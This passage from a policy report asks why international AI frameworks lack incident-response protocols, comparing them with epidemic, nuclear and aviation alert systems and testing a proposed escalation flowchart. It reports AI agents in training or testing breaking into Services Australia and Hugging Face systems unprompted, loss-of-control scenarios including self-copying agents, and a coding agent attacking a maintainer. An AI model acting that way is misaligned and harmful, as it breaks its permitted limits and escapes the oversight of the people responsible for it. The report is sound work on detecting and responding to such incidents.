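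Scientific uncertainty does not fully explain why the international frameworks have stayed conceptual. The EU had the same unreliable tests as everyone else, yet it created a reporting duty with deadlines in days and a named recipient. Contact points and message formats don't need settled science. A government can staff a telephone line without knowing how to measure a dangerous capability, and the OECD was able to propose a common format for AI incident reports in 2025. If scientific doubt were the main cause, the international texts would be vague about thresholds but specific about contact points, and in fact they are vague about both.

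### Who pays for being prepared

Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2026 conference paper from the University of Amsterdam, gives the fullest argument from incentives. It examines why AI companies' safety policies contain so little about coordinating with others once something has gone wrong.

1. A company profits from moving fast and reaching many users. Society gains more from being able to absorb a shock. Left alone, the company will spend less on resilience than everyone together would want.
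2. Resilience is a public good. Its benefits reach many parties, including those who paid nothing, while the costs fall on whoever slows development, narrows a release or keeps staff on standby. Each party does better if somebody else pays.
3. A written trigger reduces a company's freedom. Once managers have committed to a specific response, they have less to bargain with when they deal with regulators and competitors, so they prefer to leave the matter open.
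4. Good triggers are expensive to design and bad ones do damage. A trigger that goes off too often loses credibility and brings pressure to relax it. One that goes off too rarely lets harm build up unnoticed.
5. Somebody has to keep the system running. Without steady money, live monitoring shrinks to an occasional check-in that gives no early warning, and the people who set the next budget see even less reason to fund it.

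Invented numbers can illustrate the public-good problem. Suppose a warning office costs its host country $2 million a year, and its warnings save each of forty countries, including the host, $200,000 a year in expected losses. Together the forty countries gain $8 million a year, but the host gets back only a tenth of what it spends, so no country acting alone would open an office. In general, an office that costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* countries is worth having whenever *nb* is greater than *c*, but if *b* is not also greater than *c*, it won't get built unless countries agree to share the cost or to open one each.

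Mengesha's free-riding argument was about companies, and it applies only partly to governments. It helps explain why a state might not send warnings. A state that reports a failure by one of its own companies suffers the embarrassment, and perhaps some lost business, while most of the benefit goes abroad. The argument is weaker at explaining why a state wouldn't set up a way to receive warnings, because a country that publishes a monitored phone number gets much of the benefit itself. Free-riding doesn't explain why Australia hadn't told AI companies where to call, since doing so would have protected its own systems at almost no cost.

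A list of contact points may be closer to a technical standard than to a public good, because it isn't much use until other countries have joined, but once they have, no country gains by leaving. If so, governments mostly need to agree on a date and a format, which is easier than getting one of them to pay for everyone else.

Incentives and scientific uncertainty can also make each other worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players must together contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. When the players didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each player held back because they doubted that the others would contribute enough. Better measurement of AI risk might therefore help cooperation indirectly, by making governments more confident that others will act. Mengesha prefers to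 address the doubt about others directly, by having companies and governments show each other their response plans in advance.

### Wording that everyone can sign

Each government in a negotiation has a range of texts it could accept. Two governments' ranges may overlap a lot, but the overlap among fifty can shrink to almost nothing. Vague wording widens the overlap because each government can accept the same sentence under its own interpretation. Whoever has to apply the text is then left with the disagreement.

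The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated its AI convention with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. They disagreed about how the treaty should apply to private companies. The United States wanted each state to decide how far the treaty would apply to companies, while the European Commission wanted them covered.

Article 3 of the final text only partly settles how the convention applies to private companies. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It files a declaration saying which it has chosen, and may change the declaration at any time. The United States and the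 EU signed on the day the treaty opened for signature.

The compromise won signatures from both sides by loosening the rules for private companies, which include nearly all frontier developers. This is fairly strong evidence that bargaining produces vague text, but weaker evidence about incident procedures, because the dispute was over who the treaty covers. Nothing in the published text shows that any delegation asked for an emergency contact point and was refused, and the negotiators may never have discussed one.

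Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give a broader version of this explanation in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that the main players' interests are too far apart for better summits and clearer principles to help. In their account, the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Middle powers are less willing to accept strict rules because they fear losing access to the technology. Wilkinson and colleagues think voluntary codes risk recording these positions without changing them, and they expect rapid progress only after a crisis.

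The reasons Wilkinson and colleagues give explain very well why no treaty limits frontier development, but they explain less well why governments have no agreed telephone number for warnings. A government can warn another about a runaway agent without accepting a limit on its industry or opening its companies' weights to inspection. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains, and a duty to warn could be one of the narrowest. Bargaining probably does more to explain the absence of agreed actions, because a promise to shut down a model at another country's request would affect both sovereignty and commercial advantage.

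### Prevention first

Mengesha also observes that most work on AI governance focuses on preventing harm. Developers align and test their models, set rules for their use and submit to audits, and governments pass laws about these practices. Far less work has gone into withdrawing faulty models, responding to incidents, coordinating across sectors or managing crises, and Mengesha describes these efforts as ad hoc or underdeveloped.

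There are decent reasons for putting prevention first. Safety engineers rank protective measures by reliability. They try to design a hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and leave instructions to the user until last, because guards can fail and people don't always read instructions. An alert system comes into use only after all of these have failed. Mengesha accepts that the case for preventive spending remains strong, but doubts that even 99 percent reliability would contain every failure in systems this complex. A simple calculation supports this doubt. If a safeguard holds in 99 percent of test runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred runs, which a developer may carry out in an afternoon, is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

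The Oxford-led survey is an example of this habit. To keep the scope manageable, Ziosi and colleagues left out separate treatment of communication, monitoring and reporting, which most risk management standards include throughout the process. Incident reporting appears in one passage near the end, as a kind of mitigation. This was a reasonable choice for a paper that was already very long, but if specialists listing a field's unsolved problems give reporting so little space, a drafting committee could easily do the same. The World Internet Conference's ratings are consistent with this, with stable arrangements far more common for standards than for incident reporting.

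The focus on prevention is a slightly unsatisfying explanation because it needs explaining itself. Companies may prefer talking about testing to talking about failure, which would make incentives the underlying cause. Ministers may dislike planning in public for accidents they have promised to prevent. But the focus on prevention does explain why cheap measures that nobody opposes are missing, which is hard to explain in other ways.

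### What a review of 95 frameworks adds

If bargaining fully explained why frameworks stay conceptual, academics would write more practical ones than diplomats do, because academics don't need countries to sign them. *AI Governance Risk Tiering for Sustainable Digital Infrastructure* (Albulayhi and Alkhalifah, 2026) reviews 95 peer-reviewed studies and treats each as a governance framework. None was included as an official instrument.

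Their search of journal databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2025 returned 2,918 records. They screened 817 of these, assessed 259 in full, and kept the 95 that scored at least 3.5 out of 5 for quality. They then rated how thoroughly each covered topics such as privacy, ethics, security and accountability, reserving the top rating for explicit, operational mechanisms. By their count, 71 of the 95 gave explicit and prescriptive guidance on privacy and 55 had high coverage of ethics. Fewer offered working procedures or measurable controls for accountability, security or bias. In a separate count, 42 frameworks addressed both privacy and ethics, 30 only privacy, 14 only ethics and 10 neither.

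Those last four numbers add up to 96, not 95, and there are other problems. The abstract gives 450 records where the method section gives 2,918, and a summary table of coverage levels doesn't match the figure of 71. Of the 95 studies, 37 come from a single journal on digital government. The set also seems to include works that few people would call AI governance frameworks, such as a 2008 survey of differential privacy (a mathematical way of hiding individuals in a dataset), which is well outside the search dates.

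The exact counts therefore deserve little weight, and Albulayhi and Alkhalifah didn't measure cross-border response. Their general finding of a gap between principles and controls is easier to believe, because they cite earlier work that describes the same gap. It suggests that writers on AI governance tend to put values before procedures even when they have no foreign government to satisfy. This is modest evidence that bargaining between governments doesn't fully explain why the frameworks have stayed conceptual, and that habit is part of the reason.

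### Which explanation fits which missing part

The explanations are easier to reconcile if we split the protocol into its six parts, because each part seems to be missing for somewhat different reasons. We used judgment to match reasons to parts below, and someone who knew more about the negotiations might change a few of the matches.

| Missing part | Best-fitting explanation | Main reason for doubt |
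|---|---|---|
| Trigger and threshold | Unsettled science | The EU wrote one under the same uncertainty |
| Sender with a deadline | Incentives | OpenAI has warned many organisations, in Australia's case with no duty to do so |
| Named recipient | Focus on prevention | A few countries do have arrangements for notifying others |
| Required content | Focus on prevention | Governments share no definition of a reportable incident |
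| Authority for agreed actions | Bargaining | Each state could settle its own domestic powers without foreign consent |
| Rehearsal and review | Incentives | A tabletop exercise costs very little |

The trigger, in the first row, depends most on science. Governments could name recipients, agree on a message format and hold exercises while researchers still disagree about thresholds. The trigger could be crude at first. Two officials could apply the condition "An AI agent has entered a computer system in your country without permission" the same way in most cases, without measuring the agent's capability.

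### The case for conceptual texts

There is a reasonable argument for agreeing on concepts first, because people need a common name for a kind of event before they can report it to each other. Shared vocabulary has already proved useful in AI. The OECD's definition of an AI system appears almost word for word in the Council of Europe's convention, and the EU's AI Act uses a similar one, so lawyers in dozens of countries can now work from roughly the same definition. Nuclear agencies went further and agreed on a scale for classifying incidents, which, as Mengesha notes, lets them interpret each other's reports without negotiating the terms during a crisis.

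Procedures written early can also use the wrong criteria. If the governments at Bletchley Park in 2023 had written a reporting rule, they might well have limited it to publicly released models or to misuse by people. Either rule would have missed the break-ins at Services Australia and Hugging Face, where agents in training or testing acted without anyone directing them to. Governments would perhaps have had a false sense of being covered, and a rule written into a treaty would have been slow to amend. A badly aimed rule can also produce too many reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that regulators already risk being overloaded as the volume of reports grows.

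This defence is persuasive for thresholds but much less so for contact points, because officials can correct a wrong telephone number in a day. Drafters can also limit the damage from a wrong threshold by putting the duty to warn in the agreement and the list of reportable events in an annex that officials revise every year.

Waiting also carries risks. Mengesha points out that nuclear safety and public health built up trust and working procedures over decades, partly by learning from disasters. That way of learning is hard to accept for AI, which may leave less time to respond and do more harm when a response fails. Mengesha concludes that coordination has to work before people agree about the threats. That may be a lot to ask of governments, but a modest procedure that they revise after each incident seems better than a complete one that arrives after several incidents.

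A conceptual framework is more likely to be developing than stalled if each new version adds a name, a date or a duty that the previous one lacked. Other signs of progress are that an official has to write the next version by a deadline and that governments use the text when something goes wrong. A framework's age doesn't settle the question, because some subjects take a long time.

By these signs the record is mixed, and rather poor on incidents. Later lawmakers reused the OECD's definition, which is what a useful conceptual stage should lead to. But the revised OECD principles still list no contact for reporting incidents, the G7 code's questionnaire is no closer to an alert system, and the Council of Europe's convention sets no date for a later instrument. All of these texts predate the break-ins of 2026, so their drafters can fairly say that they had no such case to consider. The next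 versions can draw on two, both with published timelines. If those versions still don't specify who should receive incident reports, it will be hard to keep describing them as a stage toward operational protocols.

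## What can be learned from alert systems for epidemics, nuclear accidents and aviation?

Governments have agreed on cross-border alert systems for epidemics, nuclear accidents and plane crashes. Unlike the international AI texts, these systems specify who must warn whom and what the warning must contain.

| System | What prompted it | Time from first step to adopted text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
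| International Health Regulations (2005) | SARS, which revived a revision requested in 1995 | About ten years | June 2007 |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | The Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 | Five months | October 1986 |
| Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation | No single accident; part of the post-war rules for international flight | About five years | December 1951 |

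The nuclear convention took effect quickly partly because its drafters set a very low threshold for entry into force. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's circular *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three states consented to be bound on the day it opened for signature, and it took effect 30 days later. A state could consent by signature alone, without a vote in parliament. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention took twenty months to receive its first ratification.

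### Epidemics

The original International Health Regulations of 1969 covered six diseases. PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from the WHO's office for the Americas, says later amendments cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague. SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, and China told the WHO in February 2003. The delay did not break any reporting rule, because SARS was not one of the three listed diseases.

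The 2005 version therefore combines a short list with a set of questions. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text, although eleven states, including the United States, have rejected its latest amendments. Annex 2 takes officials through these steps:

1. They check whether the event involves smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS. If it does, a single case is enough and the state must notify the WHO.
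2. If the event involves another disease known to spread quickly across borders, such as cholera, yellow fever or Ebola, they go on to four questions. They do the same for any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause.
3. They ask whether the event's impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.
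4. If at least two answers are "yes", the state must notify. Otherwise it waits and reassesses when more information arrives.

A hospital might have nine patients with pneumonia, negative tests for the usual causes, and two nurses who have fallen ill. The annex's guidance lists cases among health staff as a sign of serious impact and an unknown agent as a sign of an unusual event. That makes two "yes" answers, so the government must report the cluster before anyone has identified the cause.

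The Regulations require each state to have the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours of their reaching national level. The state then has 24 hours to notify the WHO, so the whole process should take at most three days. If OpenAI and the US government had followed a similar timetable, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by about 15 August 2026 instead of 10 September.

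States must build the capacity to meet the 48-hour limit, but the limit isn't part of their duty to notify, so it is weaker than it looks. During the recent negotiations, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed requiring an assessment within 48 hours of the national office receiving the information, and Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar, according to a compilation by WHO (2023). The adopted Article 6 has no such limit, so states can still delay notification by assessing slowly.

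The national office that sends these notices is called the National IHR Focal Point. States must keep its contact details up to date and confirm them every year. The focal point must also pass information to the rest of its own government, including hospitals, border posts and other ministries. This second duty addresses the problem Australia had in September 2026, when a warning took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

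Under Articles 9 and 10, the WHO can use reports from doctors, newspapers or other sources without waiting for a state to notify it, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must reply within 24 hours with whatever information it has. If it then refuses the WHO's offer of help, the WHO should tell other states what it knows when the risk is large enough to justify doing so. The WHO can't enter a country uninvited, and its recommendations during an emergency are not binding.

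### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not tell other countries about Chernobyl until the evening of 28 April 1986, almost three days after the explosion. By then, radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention that September.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), in the text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires a state to report an accident when three conditions are met. The accident must involve a listed type of facility or activity, radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state therefore has to report an accident that is likely to cause such a release without waiting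 for the release to happen. This duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction.

The state must report in two stages. It must first tell the countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "forthwith" what has happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever it has from a longer list that includes the cause, the expected development of the accident, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures. It must keep this information up to date. The drafters did not define "forthwith" in hours.

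The IAEA passes the first message on to its members and other states that may be affected, provides later information on request, and keeps a list of contact points that must be available continuously. But the Convention does not give it a right like the WHO's to ask for an explanation from a government that has not reported an event. The Convention's list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, and states may choose whether to report accidents outside that list.

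The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to help officials explain an event's severity to the public. Its levels run from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident), and each is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are rated 0. Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the loss of radiological barriers inside the facility, and the failure of safety layers. An event that released no radioactive material can still be rated for failed safety layers, so the scale also covers near misses.

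National authorities assign the rating, and the Convention's duty to notify doesn't depend on it. The 2011 Fukushima accident shows why this is sensible. Japan rated it 4 the day after the earthquake, 5 about a week after and 7 a month after. If the duty to warn had begun at level 5, neighbouring countries could have waited a week for a warning. A severity scale is useful for describing events consistently but is a poor trigger for warnings, because people seldom know the severity when a warning would help most.

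### Aircraft accidents

Annex 13 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, sets the rules for investigating crashes. The foreword to the current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), traces the rules to expert meetings in 1946 and 1947 and mentions no accident that prompted them.

A plane crash can involve five countries. An airliner designed in France and assembled in Germany might be registered in Ireland, leased to a Spanish airline and crash in Morocco. Morocco, as the state where the accident occurred, must notify the other four and lead the investigation, and each of the four may appoint a representative to take part. Morocco may also delegate the investigation to another state. If it neither investigates nor delegates, the other states may ask in writing to take over, starting with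 Ireland as the state of registry, and should go ahead if Morocco agrees or doesn't answer within 30 days. When a plane crashes outside any state's territory, the state of registry investigates.

Two of the notification rules closely fit the AI cases of 2026. If the state where a serious incident took place doesn't know about it, the state of registry or the operator's state must tell it. Services Australia was similarly unaware for almost three months. The first notice must also go out quickly, and under the annex "its dispatch shall not be delayed due to the lack of complete information". OpenAI took 29 days to check its facts before writing to Australia.

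Annex 13 also has a useful definition of a near miss, which it calls a serious incident and defines as an incident with a high probability of an accident. According to a note, serious incidents and accidents differ "only in the result". States must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft of more than 2,250 kilograms. The rules on notifying and investigating serious incidents date only from 1994, 43 years after the first edition.

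The annex says that the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A pilot who expects investigators to hand a statement to a prosecutor will probably say less, and the next crew may then make the same mistake. So the state must keep witness statements, cockpit recordings and similar records out of other proceedings unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosing them outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Courts can still punish people in separate proceedings.

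### How the systems have performed

The Regulations' best-known failure was in the COVID-19 pandemic. The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the city's health authority and from an online disease-reporting service. On 1 January it asked China for information, and on 3 January Chinese officials sent details of 44 patients. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

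An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed the response to COVID-19 in 2021. It concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, and that many governments then lost most of February waiting to see what would happen. The panel partly blamed the International Health Regulations, which it thought did more to constrain fast action than to help it. It recommended letting the WHO publish what it knows about an outbreak without first getting the government's approval.

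The international alert system worked better in the 2009 influenza pandemic. An American laboratory identified the new virus in a patient on 15 April, the United States notified the WHO on 18 April, and the WHO declared an emergency a week later. An outside review committee reported in 2011 that the Regulations had left the world better prepared, but that many countries still lacked the required surveillance and laboratories. The pandemic was a fairly easy test of the system because the United States had excellent laboratories and little reason to hide two mild cases.

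The Ebola epidemic of 2014 showed why a government might hesitate to report an outbreak. In 2015, a panel assessing the WHO's response found that almost a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures beyond those the WHO had recommended. A country that reports an outbreak may therefore lose flights and trade. The International Health Regulations ask other states to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but contain no penalty for those that impose them.

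The nuclear alert system has clearly failed at least once, when it could not get any country to admit to a radioactive release that sensors had detected within days. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally, in amounts too small to endanger people in most of Europe. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. Scientists later combined the measurements and traced the release to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility.

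The aviation investigation system is under most strain when the investigating state caused the accident. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, and the government denied it for three days. Annex 13 gave Iran the lead in the investigation, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board complained that the final report did not explain why the missiles had been fired. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine instead delegated the main investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost more citizens than any other country. The Dutch published their final report 15 months after the crash.

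These cases are among the most famous, so they are hardly typical. Staff handle many routine alerts that attract no attention. But the reviews suggest that governments still had reasons to stay silent even when a procedure existed, and that the WHO's ability to start from other people's reports mattered a great deal when China had not formally notified it.

### Features that carry over to AI

The first is a short list of events that officials must always report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, base part of their proposed framework on the four diseases in Annex 2. Their list covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. Any of these would lead to international escalation, even without confirmed harm.

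Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm occurs because there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the risk and its consequences. A developer may know that someone has copied its model but not what that person does with it.

The list has to be short because the number of reported AI incidents is large and growing. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports a rise from about 400 documented incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, based on an OECD monitor. Most would not interest a foreign duty officer. But SARS shows the danger of relying only on a list, so an AI protocol would also need a few general questions for events that nobody foresaw. Governments could start with the list, since the questions would take longer to settle.

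Standing contact points are the easiest feature to copy. They need only a staffed office, an annual check that the phone number still works, and a rule about whom the office must notify within its own country.

Protection for reporters is harder to copy because the older systems protect different things. The WHO generally does not share a state's notification widely until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread. The nuclear convention lets states mark information as confidential. Annex 13 protects the people who talk to investigators. An AI protocol would probably need some version of each, since the government, the company and the engineer who noticed the problem all have reasons to keep quiet. Aviation protects the investigators' records but leaves prosecutors free to collect their own evidence. That seems right for AI too, because a no-blame rule could otherwise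 let companies escape the consequences of carelessness.

The remaining feature is a technical body that can ask governments questions. Comparing the WHO with the IAEA suggests that a body that only forwards messages is much less useful when a government stays silent. An AI body with powers like those in Article 10 could have contacted the US government after seeing an outside researcher's report, and the government would have had a day to reply. Governments could give this job to an existing organisation or a new one.

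### Where the analogy is weakest

In an epidemic, patients, doctors, laboratories and journalists all hold some of the evidence, so a government has trouble suppressing all of it. The evidence of an AI control incident may exist only in one company's logs. As far as the public record shows, only OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about a month, so a technical body would have had nothing to ask about. This is a strong objection to copying the older systems unchanged, because they all assume that the responsible government can find out what happened on its territory. The international part of an AI protocol would be of limited use without a domestic law requiring developers to tell their own government about incidents.

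The aviation model is also harder to apply to AI because the evidence can be split between countries. Morocco can lead the investigation of a crash in Morocco because the wreckage is there. If Australia had led the investigation of the Medicare breach, its investigators would have had the damaged server, but OpenAI had the model and the records of what it did. A joint investigation would make more sense, with the developer's government required to secure the company's records.

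Speed is a second problem. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to gain wide access to Hugging Face's systems, so a timetable of up to 72 hours would have been too slow to help. A person can also send a copy of a model abroad much faster than an emergency committee can meet. These examples mainly support setting shorter deadlines and letting the company warn the victim directly, without waiting for governments. Contact points and fixed message formats matter even more when time is short.

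AI incidents also lack a physical signal. Sweden discovered Chernobyl because radiation crossed the border and set off alarms, and the ruthenium release came to light in the same way. Sweden would get no comparable warning if an AI company abroad lost control of a model. Break-ins leave traces on the victim's computers, and Hugging Face found them, but Services Australia did not. If an agent copied itself to rented servers, there might be no obvious victim. Governments joining an AI protocol would therefore have to rely more on what others chose to tell them, and would have fewer ways to catch a state or company that stayed silent.

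AI incidents are also harder to classify. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but there is no agreed test for "loss of control". Mengesha gives the examples of a model that only partly escapes, leaving its level of risk unclear, and a cyberattack that then compromises safety procedures in a biology laboratory. Officials could argue for days about which list, if any, such an event belonged on.

Finally, frontier AI is a strategic asset, and a full account of a control incident could show rivals what a country's best models can do and where their defences are weak. Nuclear technology was also strategic in 1986, at the height of an arms race, yet the Soviet Union and the United States still accepted the Early Notification Convention. It helped that the drafters left out weapons and asked for facts about a release, not about reactor designs. AI negotiators could similarly ask which systems were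 affected, when, and how the agent got in, but not what the model can do. The line would be harder to draw for AI, because one frontier model can serve both civilian and military users, and the way an agent broke in may itself be the capability that its government wants to keep secret.

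## When should an AI incident trigger an international response?

Governments must report even a single case of smallpox to the WHO, but they have no similar rule for AI incidents. The most detailed proposal for one is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), by Gomez, Ball and colleagues from the AI policy organisations Arcadia Impact and The Future Society. It sets out a flowchart of eight criteria that ends in one of three outcomes. The short list of automatic triggers described above is one step in that flowchart.

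Escalating an incident means bringing in other countries for a joint response. An alert gives them information or an offer of help. A discarded incident gets no international response, though national authorities may still deal with it. The flowchart doesn't cover what governments do after the decision.

### The eight criteria

The team began with 27 possible questions. They kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent in another field and could be answered early. They dropped the question of intent, for instance, because officials seldom know it at the start and health officials must report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

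1. **AI involvement.** Officials ask whether an AI system helped cause the event, and how sure they are. They discard the event if they are fairly confident that AI played no part. If the evidence is unclear, they keep the case open and look for more.
2. **Scope.** Some laws leave out military or national security uses. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, so that officials don't lose sight of severe events.
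3. **Immediate triggers.** Officials escalate at once for anything on the short list. The help with weapons must be expert-level, the stolen weights must belong to a dangerous model and nobody must have confirmed containment, and loss of control means that the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
4. **Patterns.** Officials look for earlier events with the same cause. They assess events together if they occurred within about 30 days and share a technical cause, such as the same model. The window is about 60 days for a similar setting or group of users, and about 90 days when different models behave in the same way, because such patterns take longer to notice.
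5. **Harm.** Officials check whether the harm fits one of ten categories, which include physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. They then rate it on a five-level scale from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any one category means escalation.
6. **Spread.** Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. If only one country has confirmed harm but the incident is still spreading across borders, officials escalate when containing it requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible. Otherwise they send an alert.
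7. **Permanent damage.** Officials escalate a contained incident if some of its harm is irreversible and has consequences for other countries.
8. **Near misses.** Officials send an alert if the event could have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries. They discard everything else.

Gomez and colleagues define *D*, a number from 0 to 1, as the share of a change that nobody can undo. Officials estimate it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model and its data, and repairing the effects on society. If control is permanently lost, *D* is 1 for the steps that follow.

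The overall damage is *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the cost per affected party, *N* is the number of parties, *D* is the share of their losses that is permanent, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new working state. Suppose an incident costs each of 1,000 firms $20,000, and reaching a new working state costs another $1 million. If experts think between 10 and 60 percent of the firms' losses are permanent, the damage is between $3 million and $13 million.

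Officials would start from the worst case, 60 percent, and revise it later. The reasoning comes from a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that keeping options open has a value of its own when damage may be irreversible and better information is coming. But Gomez and colleagues offer the full formula only as background and set no value of *D* at which officials should escalate; any permanent harm with consequences abroad is enough.

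The rule on spread has a similar gap because it sets no minimum severity, which a working version would need. Read literally, the flowchart would call for an international response if a shop's chatbot short-changed one customer in France and another in Belgium, because that would be confirmed financial harm in two countries.

### Ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues took ten reported incidents through the flowchart. Five ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard.

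| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Spread to at least twelve countries |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Spread and irreversible harm |
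| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Police in India stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause |
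| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made articles and videos | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A network linked to the same agency seeded the internet with propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Combined severity |

The school shooting is the easiest case to rule out. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, so the company might have been able to warn someone, but there was no evidence that the chatbot had contributed to the attack. If it had encouraged the attacker, the case would have gone on to the other criteria.

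The ricin case is less clear. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped, so the team stopped at the first criterion. Confirmation that AI had helped make the poison would have triggered immediate escalation, but the investigators and the chatbot's developer would hold the records that could settle this. Under the team's rule, an unclear case should stay open. Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status, which would suit this case better than discarding it.

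The team discarded the military case under a military exclusion, which contradicts their written rules because their second criterion excludes nothing. They estimated the case's severity at level 5, so under the flowchart they would have escalated it, and the totals would have been six escalations, two alerts and two discards. They suggest referring such cases to defence channels.

The paper also gives inconsistent reasons for escalating the Grok case. In one passage the case escalates because of its combined severity, while in another it reaches only level 3 and escalates because of its spread. The team's ratings of the chatbot case also differ between passages. The outcomes don't change, but assessments by two governments that had never worked together would presumably differ more than one team's do.

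The test is useful for finding faults in the rules, but it is weak evidence that they work. The same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged whether each one met the criteria, and no independent raters repeated the exercise. They picked the ten cases to cover different risks and difficult situations, so the five escalations don't show how often real incidents would qualify. An inexpensive next step would be to give the same case files to officials in several countries and count how often they agree.

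### Why a trigger can miss an incident

Before a trigger can apply, people must have data about an event and then use definitions to classify it as a recognised type of incident. Gomez and colleagues argue that a gap in the data or the definitions will stop even a well-written trigger from working. They identify three causes of missed incidents in *Designing escalation criteria* and a fourth in the shorter version, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

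One cause is waiting for confirmed harm, which the immediate triggers are meant to prevent. If the law requires developers to report stolen weights only after someone is injured, the report may come after the damage or not at all.

Assessing incidents one at a time can also hide serious harm. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, and an official who looked at each separately would never escalate. Assessing incidents together requires data from many sources, but a developer can usually see only its own systems. Sharing data between companies would help detect some patterns, but not all. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, and most of the incidents in it left no useful signal in any developer's records.

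The time windows are also a problem, because investigators linked some of the Russian incidents months or years after they happened. By then the 90-day window had closed, and the flowchart has no way to reopen it.

Another cause is legal wording that nobody can test quickly. The EU's AI Act counts infringements of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as serious incidents. To apply this quickly, a company would need a list of those obligations and some idea of how a breach of each would appear in its logs. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable proxies beforehand. These could miss real violations that are hard to measure, so the legal category would have to remain as a backstop.

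Their fourth cause is treating a continuous harm as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic's researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for disempowerment, such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Neither figure shows that the chatbot caused the problem. But if the harm is real, it has no start date and is present in many countries, so it would permanently meet the rule on spread, and officials could either keep responding indefinitely or learn to ignore it.

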